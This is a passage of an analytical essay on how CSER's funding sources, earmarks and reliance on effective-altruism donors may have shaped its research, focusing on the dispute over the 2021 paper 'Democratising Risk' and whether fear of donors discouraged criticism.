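He raised the matter again in a comment under Maas's talk. He guessed that the best work Maas had described was at least a hundred times as valuable as the worst, and asked whether donors could fund some parts of CSER without the others. Maas replied that they could, and that this was common at academic institutes. Large institutional funders often wanted their money to go to a particular risk, and he believed individuals had also supported particular projects. CSER's online donation form had no clear way to choose a theme, but donors could arrange this by emailing the director.

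Earmarks probably did affect whom CSER could employ. A centre with enough unrestricted money can offset an earmark. If a donor pays for an AI researcher whom the centre would have employed anyway, the centre can use the money it saves to study volcanoes. CSER had little unrestricted money to move around in this way, as SFF's general support would have paid for about two and a half researcher-years.

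CSER had at least one flexible source of funding. In early 2020 it was using a grant that ran until August 2024 to recruit up to four researchers "from any relevant field of expertise", who could join existing projects or start work in new areas. This may have been the Isaac Newton Trust's grant for postdocs, which, with an equal amount in matching gifts, would have paid for just under four people for five years. If so, Cambridge's own money gave CSER more freedom to choose its subjects than most of its outside grants did.

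### Currie's case against cautious science

Adrian Currie, a philosopher who worked at CSER from 2016 to 2018, argued that ordinary scientific incentives are badly suited to studying existential risk. The worst risks may have no precedent and may not belong to any one discipline, so researchers need to explore ideas that could easily come to nothing. But young scientists get jobs by publishing steadily, and the reviewers who decide on papers and grants are usually experts in an established field, so it is safer to extend work that has already succeeded. In its 2021 statement, the University of Cambridge listed this argument among the insights that had influenced new research centres.

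Currie's argument counts against relying entirely on research councils, and it gives philanthropists a role, since a donor can back an odd idea without asking a panel. But if a few donors with similar views supply most of the money in a field, researchers will learn which odd ideas those donors like. Currie's argument best supports funding that lets researchers change their minds, such as general support or long posts in an open field. Templeton's first grant came fairly close to this, even though it was a project grant, because its plan allowed for failure.

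The argument is weaker for some risks. For example, working out which undersea cables run near volcanoes depends more on patience and good data than on unusual creativity, and reviewers can judge that work well through ordinary peer review.

Avin, also at CSER, studied the more radical remedy of choosing some grants by lottery. His 2018 paper "Mavericks and lotteries" discusses two funding schemes in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation that added random selection to encourage novel ideas. A lottery would also weaken the incentive to guess a funder's tastes. Applicants might still have to show that their proposal was good enough to enter the draw, but pleasing the funder beyond that would not improve their chances.

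### CSER's advice to funders

CSER was also trying to influence funders. In its 2021 statement, Cambridge credits its researchers with helping to shape the field by advising "philanthropic funders" and new research centres outside universities. The organisations it names include the Global Challenges Foundation and FLI, one of CSER's donors.

Cambridge had a reason to emphasize CSER's influence on FLI, because the national assessment helps determine how much public research money each university receives. Its evidence for that influence is a testimonial from FLI's president, with no example of a grant that FLI made differently as a result.

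The Global Challenges Foundation had commissioned two reports. One argued that the field lacked a unified method and that a "suitably committed funder" could transform it. The report said the foundation was in a "uniquely strong position" to be that funder. This advice may well have been right, but CSER was an obvious candidate for any money that followed.

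## Did reliance on existential-risk donors discourage criticism?

Some senior researchers tried to stop a critical paper in 2021 because they were worried about donors, according to its authors. But nobody has publicly shown that a donor withdrew or refused funding for CSER because of criticism.

In the paper *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Total utilitarianism holds that the more happy lives there are, the better. Transhumanism holds that there is value in people becoming, or being replaced by, enhanced or digital beings. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever is best for the very long-run future.

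On this approach, missing out on a vast high-tech future is about the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that under Nick Bostrom's original definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without much new technology. Few people would put that in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp thought it dangerous for a field to rely on such unusual values, partly because those values could be used to justify extreme measures like mass surveillance. They wanted the field to include a wider range of researchers, and they wanted citizens' assemblies to judge the policies.

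They also complained that millionaires and billionaires provided a disproportionate share of the field's support and often held advisory positions. Their evidence was stronger for FHI, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, than for CSER. They gave no amounts for CSER and mentioned only that Tallinn was a co-founder and Elon Musk an adviser. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer called the whole field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". That description fits CSER's published grants poorly, because most of them came from Templeton.

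### The attempt to stop the paper

Cremer gave her account of the paper in an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, and the published version was the twenty-eighth. She and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. One argument was about whether EA funders would stop supporting them and "the institutions we're affiliated with", which included CSER.

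Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate the field, and that the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders who favoured that approach. Many of them were senior scholars. They said in private that criticising EA's central figures could lose them funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was warranted.

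One of the two authors added in the discussion that some of these people had influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs. The authors had asked these people for evidence and found their answers unconvincing. They kept the names private and did not want readers to focus on FHI or CSER, because they thought the problem had little to do with either organisation as a whole. It is therefore possible that nobody at CSER tried to stop the paper.

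Cremer also said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the authors had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. If most of those reviewers were effective altruists, the selection itself would have produced part of the correlation.

Other people had similar fears. Many effective altruists thanked the authors privately but said they would not have dared to write the paper themselves. One person commented anonymously because open disagreement would "probably destroy" any chance of a job or grant from an EA organisation. Another forum post, *speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, lists the fear of annoying an important funder among those that affect what people say in public.

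### What the funders said

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, said he was sorry about what the authors had gone through. He offered to find money for in-depth criticism of EA or longtermism and invited people to email him.

Several grantmakers also replied. One, whom others in the thread called Nick, promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy agreed, was glad the paper was out, and wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular EA ideas.

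These statements are weak evidence of how funders behave, because funders that punish critics are unlikely to admit it. But the statements make retaliation more embarrassing, and an offer of money is stronger evidence than a denial.

The assurances also mattered less to CSER than to FHI, because CSER had no known grants from either funder. A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy pointed out that the organisation couldn't cut funding it didn't provide.

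Another grantmaker said that criticism of orthodox views would count strongly in an applicant's favour "so long as it's well argued". The condition is sensible, but people find fault more easily with an argument when they dislike its conclusion.

### Was the paper any good?

Some of the hostility may have had nothing to do with money. In the comments under Cremer's post, Rubi J. Hudson called the paper poorly argued and said it took on too much at once. Hudson objected, for example, to its treatment of "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was "unclear why" this would work better than simple bans. Hudson found it hard to believe that none of their reviewers had made the case for the idea.

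Hudson thought that funders were entitled to stop supporting people who consistently argued badly, but that this paper was well within acceptable limits and no one should lose funding over it.

Cremer replied that the paper was more like a research agenda. It listed questions the field had not answered, and nobody expected the field's best-known texts to address every counterargument.

Hudson was right that this part of the paper is thin. Its main example of governments holding back a technology is a 1976 treaty that seems to have curbed the use of weather modification in war. Stopping AI would be much harder, because companies and armies have far more to gain from it. So a reviewer could easily have disliked the paper without thinking about donors. But the weak section doesn't explain why, according to Cremer, some of the people who opposed publication mentioned donors.

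Personal hostility could also explain the reviewers' reaction. Kemp had written an early draft with Emile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of longtermism, and Cremer was invited to join them in December 2020. She and Kemp later continued without Torres, mainly because they wanted a different tone and content, but also because they expected Torres's name to hurt the paper's reception. Posting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer said the reviewers she had complained about knew nothing of the Torres draft. If so, the draft can't have caused their reaction.

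### How the dispute affected CSER

Ó hÉigeartaigh had commented on a draft and, according to Cremer, called it polemical several times. He advised the authors to concentrate on one section, but also to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Cremer thought these suggestions conflicted.

When a commenter hinted that "Rubi" might be Ó hÉigeartaigh under another name, he denied it. He said he was on leave and had not read the final paper, but imagined it was much better than the draft he had seen. He didn't mention donors, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he tried to stop the paper.

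CSER's later income is a rough test of whether donors retaliated for the paper. SFF recommended money for CSER's joint programme AI:FAR in 2024. Its last listed grant to CSER itself came in 2021, before the paper. That gap is weak evidence that the paper ended SFF's support, because it isn't known whether CSER applied for anything between then and 2024.

FLI's behaviour is better evidence. Cremer and Kemp had listed *Life 3.0*, by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, among the works that showed the techno-utopian approach, and had used FLI as an example of the field's dependence on billionaires. FLI announced its $1 million grant to CSER about a year and a half later, so one critical paper by a CSER researcher evidently hadn't deterred it.

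The paper did not disappear either. An anthology on global risk reprinted it in 2024.

### Why a mistaken fear still matters

Suppose a manager thinks a paper has a 2% chance of costing the centre a £1 million grant. The expected loss is £20,000, which may be more than the manager thinks the paper is worth. The risk of losing a grant can therefore discourage criticism even if the donor does nothing.

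The fear is also hard to disprove. An Open Philanthropy representative wrote on the forum that the organisation turns down the vast majority of opportunities, for many reasons, and that most outside guesses about those reasons are wrong. This is probably true, but an applicant who is rejected after criticising a funder still can't tell whether the criticism was the cause. Colleagues who hear about the rejection may become more careful about criticising funders.

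CSER had less to fear than many groups in its field. When the paper came out, its second Templeton grant had eleven months left and was worth more each year than SFF had given CSER in total. SFF provided only a small part of the centre's known income, but its grants were general support, so losing them might have hurt more than their size suggests.

### Would more funders help?

Cremer's post called for larger changes to funding than the paper did. She wanted EA to break up its big funding bodies and make each organisation less dependent on EA money and technology billionaires. She also wanted EA to fund critical work, make funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members some control over where the money went.

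One commenter asked who was supposed to break up a private foundation. Another critic of her proposals later argued that the EA community does not own its donors' money. Both objections are fair, since nobody can force Tallinn to let a committee control his money. But a research centre can look for other donors without anyone's permission, as CSER did.

Having more funders would also make rejections more informative. A single funder might turn a critic down because of a grudge, but if six independent funders do, the work is more likely to be weak. A commenter who made this argument cautioned that funders who think alike may act like a single funder, while funders who disagree strongly will pay for projects that the others consider harmful. Another commenter thought even like-minded funders would help, because a researcher who upset one person could still go to someone else.

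For CSER, having donors who were independent of one another mattered more than having many donors. A researcher who upset Tallinn might also have put support from SFF and BERI at risk, since both relied heavily on his money. Templeton and the Isaac Newton Trust had other sources of money and no obvious reason to care about a quarrel within EA.

Publishing grants would do little to reduce the fear, because people worry about the grants they don't get. Funders would help more by telling rejected applicants why, at least in private, although this takes time and invites arguments.

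A permanent job would protect a critic better than any of these reforms. CSER's endowed professorship will give one person that protection, but its postdocs risk more by voicing criticism.

### After FTX

FTX's collapse in November 2022 wiped out one of effective altruism's largest sources of money. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of the movement. They said the crisis had strengthened their arguments, and they thought many people agreed with them but kept quiet to protect their careers and chances of future funding.

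As examples, the group named *Democratising Risk* and their own post, and argued that there would be few others because people who are afraid to criticise don't publish. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because a lack of examples would fit both a serious problem and no problem. An anonymous survey of people who have left CSER, or drafts they abandoned, would be better evidence.

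FTX illustrates a different danger from the one in Cremer's post. Even a donor who never punishes critics can go bankrupt or turn out to be a fraud. Having several independent donors helps with both problems. CSER's known exposure to FTX was small and came only through BERI.

Commenting as CarlaZoeC, Cremer argued that her reforms would have lowered the risk, but she did not claim that FTX had proved her right. She thought someone might have raised the alarm if whistleblowers had been better protected, and fewer people might have taken the money if there had been more openness. She also gave FTX credit for "regranting", which means letting other people give away some of a funder's money. This was close to what she wanted, although she thought FTX had done it without measuring how well it worked.

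She had met MacAskill to discuss her reforms and then emailed him some suggested first steps. He told her he was busy and would pass it on to his team, and she never heard back. This is only her account, but if it is accurate, EA's leaders were more willing to welcome criticism than to act on it.

### Tallinn's stake in Anthropic

Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In an online discussion of that investment, he said Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, though he thought having investors who shared its concerns might have helped it recruit staff. He also said the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth.

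Tallinn's investment in Anthropic creates a possible conflict of interest. If Anthropic does well, Tallinn has more to give, so groups that depend on him have an indirect stake in a company whose risks they may study. A CSER researcher who wanted strict limits on AI companies might have had one more reason to hesitate before saying so. But no public evidence connects the investment to anything CSER published or decided not to publish.
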